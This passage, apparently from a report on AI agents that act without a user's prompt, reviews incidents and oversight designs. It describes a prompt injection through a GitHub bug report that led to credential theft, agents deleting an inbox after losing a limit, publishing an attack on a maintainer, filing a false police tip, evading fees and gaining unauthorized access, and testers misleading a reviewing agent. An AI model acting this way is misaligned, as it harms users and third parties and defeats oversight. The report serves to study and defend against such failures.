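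Zhang and colleagues tested the OpenClaw version of January 24, 2026. A later update introduced a fix, proposed on February 16, that removes heartbeat turns ending in the fixed acknowledgement from the session transcript. The rates may therefore differ in current versions, and newer models may be harder to mislead. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the update's effect, but they point out that it does not change the underlying design, in which background reading can share a memory with the user's conversation.

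They also rate other channels that a heartbeat might monitor, using worst-case judgments rather than measurements. They judge that the agent would encounter email often, that an attack through it would take few resources, and that the potential impact would be critical.

The agents in this experiment were vulnerable because the harness stored a stranger's claims in the same memory as the user's conversation. The agents had little initiative and took no drastic action. An agent with separate memories could run as often and with as much autonomy while avoiding this particular problem.

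### Cline's bug-report agent

In the Cline case of February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could trigger an AI agent by filing a bug report. Cline is an AI programming assistant with millions of installations. On December 21, 2025, its developers added the agent to their public GitHub project to analyze and answer each new bug report. The agent used Claude and could execute commands on its host machine.

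The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that an outsider could make the agent run commands by putting text in a report. The agent had limited access to the project, but the commands could interfere with a separate nightly job that held the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Khan tested the first step on his own copy of the project and wrote in *Clinejection* that the agent complied every time.

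He reported the problem to Cline on January 1, 2026, and tried three more times over the next five weeks to reach someone. Cline acted only after he published his findings on February 9. Cline says in a post-mortem, quoted at length in *Postmortem* (skybrian, 2026), that it removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong credential and left an exposed one active. On February 17, an unknown party used the exposed credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer.

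That version remained available for about eight hours. A company blog estimated about 4,000 downloads, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Fewer machines may have been affected, because one person can download a program more than once. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the incident's entry in a software vulnerability database, rates the severity as low. OpenClaw is legitimate software, the rest of the program was identical to the previous release, and Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected. However, someone with the same access could have published far more harmful software.

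The link between the agent and the stolen credential is likely but not certain. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly job between January 31 and February 3. He considers the bug-report agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* attributes the theft to the agent but adds "reportedly", while LWN's headline states the same explanation as fact.

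If that explanation is right, the agent needed no initiative to do harm. Its developers had given it a fixed task, and the outsider gave it a new aim. The trigger let an outsider start the attack at any time, and because the agent had permission to execute commands, a misleading bug report was enough to reach other systems.

Requiring a maintainer to start each run would have helped, but restricting the agent's permissions would have helped more. The attacker would have had to wait for a maintainer, and someone might have noticed the odd report, but the maintainer could also have started the agent without reading the report closely. Khan recommended restricting the agent to reading files and using a few necessary GitHub functions. A stranger could still have started the restricted agent and perhaps made it write a foolish reply, but would have had a much harder time reaching the publishing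 credentials.

People also made the damage possible by responding slowly and leaving the fix incomplete. The vulnerable agent ran for 39 days after Khan's first report, and the unauthorized release came eight days after Cline thought it had fixed the vulnerability.

### The post about a matplotlib maintainer

Also in February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post, apparently without any outsider having hijacked the agent. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent had proposed a code change that offered a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent replied with a link to its post, which accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

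In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a person to take part in new contributions. The maintainers had also reserved this task for beginners, and they later decided that the improvement was not worth having. The agent's post was about 1,100 words long. Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

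The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In the statement Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, the operator describes telling the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog frequently about its work, and create and manage its own reminders for almost everything. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reviewing the post before publication. The operator left the agent running for six days after the post was published.

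The agent's personality file included the line "Don't stand down" and another with an instruction to champion free speech. The file also allowed the agent to rewrite it. The operator does not know when the first two lines were added, so either the operator or the agent could have written them. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone.

Shambaugh collected the agent's GitHub activity, which The Shamblog describes as running continuously, day and night, for 59 hours, with the post appearing eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't rule out a message from the operator just before the post. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The post attacked Shambaugh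 himself, and his estimates rely partly on a statement that nobody can verify.

If the most likely account is right, the agent decided on its own to write the attack and could publish it because nobody had to approve the post. The operator had asked for a blog about the agent's work, but the agent chose to write about a person. A reminder it had set for itself probably led it to the rejection, but that trigger seems less important. If an operator had typed "check your code requests" every morning instead, the agent would still have found the rejection, with the same personality file and no review before publication.

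If the operator ordered the post, the agent showed little initiative, and this was a case of a person using an agent to harass Shambaugh. He would have faced the same post either way, but the difference matters to anyone deciding how much freedom to give an agent.

### Overstepping on an assigned task

An agent can also go wrong when its user has started it and is watching. Fortune (2026) reports that in February Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, posted about watching an OpenClaw agent "speedrun deleting" her inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting.

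She had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to shorten the conversation, and by her own account, which Willison quotes, her instruction was lost. She told the agent three times in three minutes to stop, but it carried on.

The amount of damage is unclear. Yue wrote in her post that the agent was deleting her inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it tried to delete emails.

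One reader suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had removed all such instructions she could find but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. High initiative may therefore have contributed. The more direct cause was that her limit existed only as a sentence in the conversation. When that sentence disappeared, the agent could still delete mail, so its autonomy increased without anyone changing a setting. Yue had started the run with a message and was present throughout, but this did not protect her inbox.

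Anthropic reported similar problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. The report describes four kinds of cases, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

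Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police form. The model had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which was about the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description of the killer.

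Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The police marked the tip as spam and did not pass it on for investigation, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic had set this task, but unlike Yue's, it called for initiative because the model had to make up tasks. The model used that freedom badly, then submitted the form without approval. Nobody was watching the automated test closely enough to notice. Although a person's assignment had started the test, the model had no more supervision while it ran than an office agent has when an email triggers it overnight.

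The other kinds of action on Anthropic's list look more like problems of autonomy. An agent that evades a fee to get data may still be pursuing its assigned goal, but by means that the person who assigned the goal would not have allowed.

### Which property did the damage

The table sorts the four main cases by what started the run and how much freedom the agent had.

| Case | Trigger | Initiative | Autonomy | Main source of the damage |
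|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline's bug-report agent | Outside event: a report from any GitHub user | Low: a fixed task | High: it could execute commands without approval | A trigger open to strangers, combined with broad permissions |
| Post about Shambaugh | Probably a reminder the agent had set | High, if the operator's account is true | High: nobody reviewed the post | Initiative, with no check before publication |
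| Yue's inbox | User's message | Probably low: she chose the task | Low by instruction, high in practice | Autonomy, after the agent lost its limit |
| False police tip | Automated test that Anthropic set up | High: the task was to invent tasks | High: nobody approved the form | Initiative, with a gap in the rules and no approval step |

The harm depended on the trigger only in the Cline case, where the trigger gave a stranger access to the agent. In the other three cases, much the same harm could have followed a request typed by a person, and in Yue's case a person had typed one. This fits Kaur and colleagues' argument that an agent is less dangerous when it starts unasked than when it does a lot based on a poor understanding of the situation.

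All four rows involve high autonomy, partly because people are more likely to hear about a harmful action if the agent carried it out than if someone rejected it first. If MJ Rathbun had drafted the same post and its operator had deleted the draft, Shambaugh would never have known about it. An agent that needs approval can propose equally harmful actions without causing a public incident. The table is therefore better evidence of how harmful proposals get carried out than of how often agents make them.

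The trigger can also matter indirectly, because nobody may be there to object when an event starts an agent at night. None of the four cases isolates this effect.

### Missing rates and comparisons

Like most incident reports, these don't include the number of similar runs that went well. There is no public count of OpenClaw agents that handled a large inbox in February without deleting anything, or that had a contribution rejected and took no further action.

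Controlled tests can measure how often an agent takes unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports on an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21 percent, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. The rate comes from one model on one hacking exercise, with internet access enabled and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off, so it does not apply to an office assistant.

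Counting incidents against a very large set of transcripts can make them look rarer than they are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It found three of the four cases, or one in 47,000, and missed the fourth because the search had overlooked some transcripts. A later two-stage scan of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. That is one in 120 million, but many of those transcripts came from work in which such an incident was hardly possible. The smaller set gives a more meaningful rate, although it too describes tests that people assigned, in which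 a faulty setup had connected the model to the open internet.

Case reports are also a biased sample of failures. Yue works on AI safety at a large company, and Shambaugh had a blog, some knowledge of OpenClaw and time to investigate. Someone without these advantages might not have realized that an agent was responsible, or might have found no one willing to listen. Retellings can add errors. Ars Technica withdrew its article about Shambaugh's case and admitted that it had attributed fabricated, AI-generated quotations to him.

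These cases also cannot show whether agents that start by themselves cause more harm than agents that people prompt, because the two groups had different models, tools and permissions and did different work. A fair comparison would give one agent the same emails and permissions in every run, and randomly choose whether a user's request or the arriving email started it. Researchers could separately vary whether the user was watching. If unprompted runs caused more harm only when nobody was watching, the cause would be the user's absence rather than the trigger.

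## Oversight of actions no one requested

When the office manager types a request, he helps with oversight in three ways: he consents to the work at a definite moment, he states what he wants, and he is at the screen when the agent begins. None of this happens when a supplier's email triggers the agent at three in the morning, so someone has to arrange substitutes in advance.

### Consent given in advance

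A standing instruction can replace the consent a user gives with a prompt, but the user has to write it before knowing what will happen. "Keep an eye on our contracts and make sure nothing catches us out" could permit a note to the budget holder, an angry letter to the supplier, or the cancellation of the contract. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT Agent, which needs a prompt to start, advises against requests such as "Check my email and handle everything". Vague wording is riskier still in a standing instruction, because the instruction applies to every later email, including those from strangers.

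The office manager could write narrower limits. Until the end of the year, the agent may read supplier emails and the budget, and may add dates to the calendar. It must ask before writing to anyone, and it may never renew or cancel a contract. These limits take thought to write and make the agent less useful. For example, if the supplier's new billing company sends the next notice, the agent will miss it because it may read only the supplier's emails.

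The end date of an owner's consent matters because consent can outlast the reason for it. Since December 2, 2026, OpenAI's dots have been able to log in to websites with their owners' saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that once the owner approves a login, the dot stays signed in until the website ends the session or the owner clears the cookies. OpenAI says that the model does not see passwords stored in 1Password, a password manager, but the dot can still use the account. An owner who approved a login on Monday so that the dot could download one invoice may not have wanted it to return on Thursday. Logging out after each task would prevent this, but the owner would have to approve the next login.

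### A reason for each run

A request also gives the user something to check the result against. If he asks for a list of renewal dates and finds a contract canceled, he knows at once that something went wrong. When an agent sends a note that nobody requested, he has to work out what the note was for before he can judge it.

The agent can supply part of this by recording its reasons before it acts. In the renewal case, it might record that an email from the supplier started the run, that the standing instruction covers contract dates, that the budget still lists the payment in December, and that a note should give the budget holder time to move it. The office manager can then see which step was wrong. For example, the date may have been right, but the agent had no permission to involve the budget holder.

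A model's account of its own reasons can be mistaken or make a bad decision sound sensible. The harness should therefore fill in the facts it already has, such as the event that started the run, the time, and the version of the standing instruction in force. The model needs to supply only the purpose. The harness should also keep the log where the agent cannot edit it. Such a log would have settled whether MJ Rathbun's operator had sent it a message just before its post about Scott Shambaugh.

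Existing designs record some of these facts. *TopoClaw* (Huang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the phone maker OPPO's research institute that manages an agent across its user's devices and group chats. The software labels every message the agent sends to others with the person it acts for, the particular agent, and the role that person has delegated to it. A recipient can tell whose agent wrote to her, but the labels don't include what started the run.

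Logs reduce privacy, because a useful record of why an agent wrote to the budget holder will contain parts of other people's emails. They also help only if someone reads them, and they are most useful after a complaint, when the reader knows which run to look for.

### Notify, question and review

A user who is away from the screen can't notice a mistake and step in, so they need some way to hear from the agent and answer it. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, describes three patterns for this in *Introducing ambient agents* (2025). In the "notify" pattern, the agent tells the user about an event and takes no action. In the "question" pattern, it asks for information it needs to continue. In the "review" pattern, it proposes an action and waits for the user to approve, edit or reject it.

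With the renewal email, the agent could notify the office manager that the date has moved but the budget has not. It could ask him whether the budget holder already knows, or show him the finished note and wait for his review. A notification can do little harm, but it leaves him all the work. Reviewing the finished note takes so little work that he may approve it without checking the date.

In Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, a recorded talk, LangChain's chief executive Harrison Chase says that "ambient does not mean fully autonomous". LangChain's prototype collects requests from agents in an "agent inbox", where the user can open each one to see what the agent proposes to do. The software saves the agent's state at every step, so the agent can wait a second or a day for an answer. The user can also return to an earlier step, change something, and let the agent continue from there. Chase's own email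 agent drafts replies and sends calendar invitations, and he still reviews its work in the inbox.

Chase argues that involving a person improves results, builds trust, and gives the agent corrections to learn from. He offers examples instead of measurements, and his company, LangChain, sells the tools. The first two reasons are still plausible. The third depends on how carefully people respond, since an agent that learns from careless approvals will learn to propose similar actions.

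An approval inbox can hold back only the actions that the agent sends to it. Reviewers don't see what the agent does before that point, so a designer has to decide what the agent may do before asking for approval.

### Limits on a run

The most cautious arrangement limits an agent to reading until a person agrees to more, as with the dots' research between conversations. Reading can still do harm. An agent that can open any web address can leak a private figure by putting it in the address, and false information it reads in the background can end up in its memory. The user also gives up some privacy, because an agent searching for unstated needs has a reason to read everything.

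Most products then require approval for certain types of action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* separates permission to read a connected account from permission to act in it, and these settings cannot override limits set by the user's workplace or the application. Rules based on type are easy to enforce but crude, because "send email" covers both a thank-you note and the warning to the budget holder, and adding a guest to a calendar entry may send an email too. A designer can do better by asking whether the user could reverse the action and whether it affects anyone else.

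Permissions also need enforcement in code. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a technical report by the makers of the health assistant Kicker, describes a test in which an assistant with read-only access tried to save a draft. The assistant's software passed the request on without checking the permission, and only the simulated email service refused it. A less strict service would have saved the draft.

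Budgets limit the harm from events the other rules don't cover. Suppose the office manager's agent acknowledges every supplier email, and the supplier's agent does the same. Each reply triggers the next, and at one exchange a minute the two agents will complete 1,440 exchanges in a day. A limit of 20 runs a day for each sender would stop the loop within 20 minutes. Limits on spending and outgoing messages work similarly. If a single limit covered the whole agent, a stranger could use it up with junk email, and the agent would not run when the real renewal notice arrived.

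Being able to undo actions makes mistakes less harmful, so an agent needs less confidence before acting. A harness can keep old versions of files, or hold an outgoing email for 15 minutes so that the user can withdraw it. The delay is a problem for urgent emails, and it helps only if the user checks the email in time. LangChain's software can return an agent to an earlier step, but this restores the agent's state without recalling emails it has already sent.

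Even an agent's memory can be hard to erase. In another of Kicker's tests, the researchers deleted an entry about a travel itinerary and confirmed that it was gone. After the assistant had been idle for 11 minutes, an entry with the same information appeared, because the software had extracted it again from the original conversation, which was still on file. The test did not cover Kicker's more thorough option, which forgets everything about a subject. A user who deletes a false cancellation deadline from an agent's notes should therefore also find the email it came from.

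The last resort is to pause the agent. If only the current run is stopped, the next heartbeat may start another within half an hour. A full pause has to cancel or suspend timers, hold new events, and stop any other agents it has started. It should also end open logins. Someone then has to decide what happens to the held events. If the office manager pauses the agent on Friday and 200 emails arrive by Monday, restarting it could set off 200 runs based on old information. He might prefer to choose from a list of the held events. Pausing also risks missing a deadline, such as one for objecting to a price rise.

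### The review load

An agent that starts by itself can request approval all day, and each request takes the user's time. An agent that runs every 30 minutes runs 48 times a day. If a quarter of those runs produce a proposal, the user receives 12 proposals a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes 24 minutes, or four hours with ten such agents.

| Share of runs that propose something | Proposals a day from one agent | Review time, one agent | Review time, ten agents |
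|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 | 4.8 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 10% | 4.8 | 9.6 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 25% | 12 | 24 minutes | 4 hours |
| 50% | 24 | 48 minutes | 8 hours |

These times don't include time lost to interruptions. If each of the 12 proposals interrupted a programmer separately while she was fixing bugs, she would lose another two to three hours, based on the 10 to 15 minutes of recovery that researchers have measured. Saving the proposals for one daily session avoids most of that loss, but the agent then has to wait until the next morning for an answer.

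Whether the reviews are worth the time depends on how many bad proposals they stop. If each review takes two minutes, one proposal in 20 is bad, and the user catches every bad one, he spends 40 minutes on reviews for each one he stops. The reviews then save time only if an average bad proposal would waste more than 40 minutes, or 80 minutes if he catches only half. By this measure, reviewing every contract cancellation would easily be worthwhile, but reviewing every calendar entry would not.

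### Habits of approval

People who face many permission requests also change how they answer them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Codex stopped often for permission at OpenAI, some users switched off the restrictions. Others wrote rules that allowed far too much, and a sizable minority let the agent run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Still others approved commands they did not understand, because they lacked the expertise or were tired of reviewing.

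*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in, which can be a sensible way to supervise it.

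In most of that study's sessions, a person had prompted the agent. An office manager who brings his Claude Code habits to an overnight agent lets it act without approving each step, as the experienced users did, but he can't interrupt a run he doesn't know about while he is asleep.

Medicine has a longer record of people clicking past warnings. The review *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) reported that clinicians overrode about half of 157,483 alerts, and that about half of the sampled overrides were judged appropriate. A high override rate may thus mean poor alerts, careless clinicians, or both.

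Repetition appears to make alert fatigue worse. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found that clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. The comparison with agents is imperfect, because a drug alert warns about an action the doctor has chosen, while an agent requests approval for an action it has proposed. In both cases, though, the quickest click lets the action go ahead. If an agent's heartbeat raises the same renewal date every morning, the office manager could get into the habit of approving its proposals and approve one he should have rejected.

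A company could measure how carefully users review an agent's proposals by occasionally inserting a harmless but clearly wrong one and recording whether the user catches it. Airport X-ray systems similarly show screeners images of fake weapons. The tests would add to users' workload and might annoy them, but without such tests a company cannot distinguish careful approvals from automatic ones.

### A second agent as reviewer

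OpenAI responded to approval fatigue by having another agent answer most of the requests. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit one part of the disk and run local commands. When it tries to do something outside the sandbox, such as contact a website, Auto-review sends the request to a separate agent, which considers what the user wants, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or denies the action.

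Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Overall, Auto-review reduced stops for human approval by a factor of about 200.

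The reviewer is separate from the agent because an agent trained to finish its task may treat an approval step as an obstacle, and the reviewer has no such task. The harness also stops a run after repeated denials, so the agent cannot keep rewording its request until it is approved.

In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3 percent of actions that resulted from three kinds of prompt injection, though only 90.2 percent when the test included deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not very serious. The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of the real requests that users had approved. The user was not necessarily right about the other 0.9 percent.

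Suppose that one in 50 of the 120 proposals the ten office agents make each day oversteps. At these rates, the reviewing agent would miss an overstep about every four days. If it passed as small a share of requests to the user as in the snapshot, he would have one proposal to review every two days, and his reviewing time would fall from four hours a day to about a minute. A tired person might well miss more than one overstep in ten, in which case the reviewing agent would improve safety as well as save time.

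The rates come from coding work and may not hold in an office. More importantly, the reviewer needs information about what the user wants, and it allows some risky actions because the user explicitly requested them. For a note that nobody requested, it can check only the standing instruction. It cannot take into account that the office manager is still negotiating unless he has recorded this somewhere it can read. In Proactivity-Gym, model judges that had the users' stated preferences still gave high trust scores to agents that overstepped.

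Auto-review also doesn't cover what an agent does inside the sandbox, and testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee or as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

*Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* describes how the company protects the persistent agents it runs internally. It combines Auto-review with sandboxing, trusted software that controls the agents from outside, a separate identity for each agent, and tools for observing their work. Separate identities help when no one requested an action, because the company can log a file change under the agent's identity instead of attributing it to the employee the agent serves.

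Its consumer product has a similar structure. According to OpenAI's September 2026 account of dots, each dot works on its own computer, follows "Custom Rules" that its owner can set, and goes through a separate check before it acts. The separate computer keeps a bad download off the owner's laptop, but it doesn't limit the effects of a mistake in a connected account, because an email sent from the dot's computer still reaches its recipient.

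### The same checks for every trigger

Huang and colleagues argue that checks in the system itself can make proactive work safe. In TopoClaw, an action may come from the user's desktop, a scheduled job or a colleague's command, and in each case it has to pass every layer of policy. They write the condition as

Safe(a, c) = Π₁(a, c) ∧ Π₂(a, c) ∧ … ∧ Πₖ(a, c)

where a is the action, c is its context, and each Π is one layer's verdict. The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single refusal stops the action. Each device also checks the actions sent to it, even if someone has taken over the central software.

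The approach prevents an agent from doing at its next heartbeat what it may not do in a conversation. Some business platforms lack this protection for agents that start automatically. Several layers can also be much stronger than one. If three layers each miss 10 percent of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three.

The three layers' mistakes may not be independent, though. If all three consult the same list of permissions, an error in the list defeats them all. The agent that answered Cline's bug reports had permission to run commands, so a check of its permissions would have let the attacker's commands through. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) is less hopeful than Huang and colleagues, calling agents of this type "insecure by default" because they combine material from strangers, autonomous action and privileged access in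 a single loop. On that view, a designer should separate these three things before adding checks.

Another problem is that the formula counts any action within the user's declared limits as safe, even one the user does not want. If the office manager asks the agent to email a note to the budget holder, the check confirms that the agent may send email, and his request confirms that he wants this note sent. If the agent decides to send the note without being asked, the same check passes but nothing confirms that he wants it sent, so the check protects him less.

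Applying the same checks to every run is a good minimum, with tighter limits for runs where there is less evidence that the user wanted them. For example, an agent could send a note that its user requested, but only draft one if an outside email triggered the run. TopoClaw partly does this with what Huang and colleagues call a "dynamic privilege downgrade" for requests that reach the agent from other people.

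### Agents that change their own instructions

All of these limits depend on the standing instruction staying as the user wrote it. Some agents can revise their own instructions, perhaps to record a lesson or to stop asking a question that annoyed the user. Each revision may look reasonable, but it affects every later run. If an agent wakes every half hour, a sentence added to its instructions will affect 1,440 runs in 30 days.

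*Safe Personal RSI*, published in November 2026, tests a way of screening such changes. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, which the researchers limit to changes in an assistant's instructions. Their procedure tests each new version of the instructions against the current one before adopting it. Both versions run on the same cases, mostly emails meant to make the assistant disclose or agree to something its owner has not authorized. If a new version fails, the procedure tries to repair it. If no version passes, the assistant keeps its current instructions.

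The researchers wrote two risky changes to the assistant's instructions. The first encouraged it to accept reasonable offers and keep its reports short. The second also told it to empty the inbox, share mailbox details on request, and avoid further questions. On the small model Qwen3-14B, the assistant committed violations in 21 of 140 attack runs with its original instructions. Adopting the first change directly raised the count to 39, and adopting the second raised it to 55. On the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, the changes led to at most one violation. A user who assigns heartbeats to a cheaper model may therefore make the agent more vulnerable to bad instructions.

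The procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempted updates across three models, 12 because they were risky and 8 because they would have made the assistant less useful. The researchers submitted the same two bad ideas repeatedly, so this rate doesn't show how often the procedure would reject ordinary revisions. A simple handwritten rule about the owner's authority did about as well in several comparisons. Compared with the original instructions, it reduced violations on Qwen3-14B to 17 of 140. For an ordinary user, a clear rule that the agent cannot edit may be more useful than an elaborate test.

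These experiments measure what happens after one deliberately bad change, but an agent that revises itself every week would more likely drift through small ones. The procedure requires each new version to be no riskier than the previous one, but the comparison can rest on as few as five runs per version. An instruction that causes a violation in one run out of ten has a 59 percent chance of causing none in five runs, so several such instructions could be accepted over many updates. Comparing each version with the user's original as well as with its predecessor would make gradual drift easier to catch. The user could also require the agent to propose changes without adopting them. This would add an approval step, but rule changes merit a brief review more than most calendar entries do.

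### Who is responsible

Companies say these controls keep users in charge. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, OpenAI stresses that users control what the agent can access, when it checks in and which actions need their approval. A critic could reply that this also makes users responsible for whatever goes wrong. In her 2019 paper on the idea, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over.

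It makes sense for the office manager to set preferences about how far the agent should go, because the company can't know that he is negotiating, and Oh and colleagues' participants disagreed about how far an agent should go. But he can't know how often the agent misreads a date or how many hidden instructions get past its defenses. Xcelcor reports OpenAI's warning that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it. A user who reads this still doesn't know whether the remaining risk is one in a hundred or one in a million, which he needs to know to decide whether to approve a login.

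Two days after dots reached OpenAI's cheaper subscription, Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* urged owners to write some instructions of their own. Its writer, Amanda Caswell, distinguishes between finding a better deal on her internet bill and signing her up with a new provider. Nearly every user would want an agent to observe that distinction, and a company can build it into the default settings. Leaving each owner to think of it would shift responsibility in the way the critic describes.

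At work, several people may share the decision. According to OpenAI's security overview for workspace agents, administrators choose which applications and actions are available, and the agent's builder configures it within those limits. In Slack, the agent generally uses its own connection or one its builder set up, because Slack cannot pause a run to check the identity of each person who invokes it. A colleague can therefore start work that relies on access someone else arranged. If the agent then deletes a file, the colleague made the request, the builder provided the access, and the administrator allowed that type of action, but perhaps none of them would have approved the deletion. TopoClaw would make the human owner accountable for what the agent says and does. That gives other people someone to complain to, but it doesn't show that the owner could have prevented the mistake.

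The law mostly holds the people and companies behind an agent responsible for what it does. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The office manager's firm could therefore be bound by a renewal that its agent accepted overnight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The law does not settle how a court should divide the blame between a user who wrote a vague instruction and a company whose agent misinterpreted it. In the European Union, new product liability rules treat software as a product if a company puts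 it on the market after December 9, 2026. They cover injuries, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, so they could help a consumer whose agent destroyed her photographs, but not a firm with an unexpected bill.
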